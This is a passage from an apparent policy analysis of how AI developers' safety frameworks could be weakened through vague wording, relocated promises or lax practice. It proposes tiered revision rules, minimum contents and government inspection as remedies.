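A developer that needs permission to weaken a precise promise has a reason to write a vague one instead, just as drug companies have a reason to leave details out of their files. The scheme can protect existing precise promises by treating any revision that replaces a number with a general phrase as a weakening. Google DeepMind's deleted figure and xAI's deleted limit would both count as weakenings.

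Getting a developer to write a precise promise in the first place is harder, and the scheme would need minimum contents as well as tiers to do it. ARI would require each framework to define its thresholds by test results or model behavior. The developer would also have to explain why its testing methods were good enough and say when it would notify the government. A regulator could also reward precision by binding developers to fewer details if they had clear thresholds and good evidence that their safeguards worked.

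Developers could also move a promise into another document, as Anthropic did with its security audits, so the list of binding elements should cover a promise wherever it appears. It would help if outsiders could read earlier versions of the other document. Anthropic's compliance framework has a change log covering four versions, but Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer available, so readers could not check the log against them.

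### Can practice weaken while the policy stays the same?

A developer can run weaker tests, fix security faults more slowly or interpret a threshold more generously without changing its framework, so there would be no revision to sort. An FDA inspector may find that a drug company has departed from its approved process, but an outside body reviewing an AI developer's framework would see only the text unless it could also carry out inspections.

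Employees may notice such a decline first. Anthropic lets its staff report possible violations of the policy anonymously and updates the board on these reports every quarter. But Greenblatt observed that employees often judge security by asking how easily they could steal a model themselves. Once a policy stops requiring protection against theft by employees, that test no longer shows whether the company is meeting its own standard.

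ARI would have the government both test models and examine the developer's records. The government could learn from the tests that a model had crossed a threshold and the developer had done nothing about it, and from the records that the developer had skipped tests it had promised to run.

Tiers without inspection could make this problem worse, because a company that cannot easily relax a promise in public has more reason to relax it in private, where nobody can object. The public learned of Anthropic's missed testing deadline only because the company chose to disclose it.
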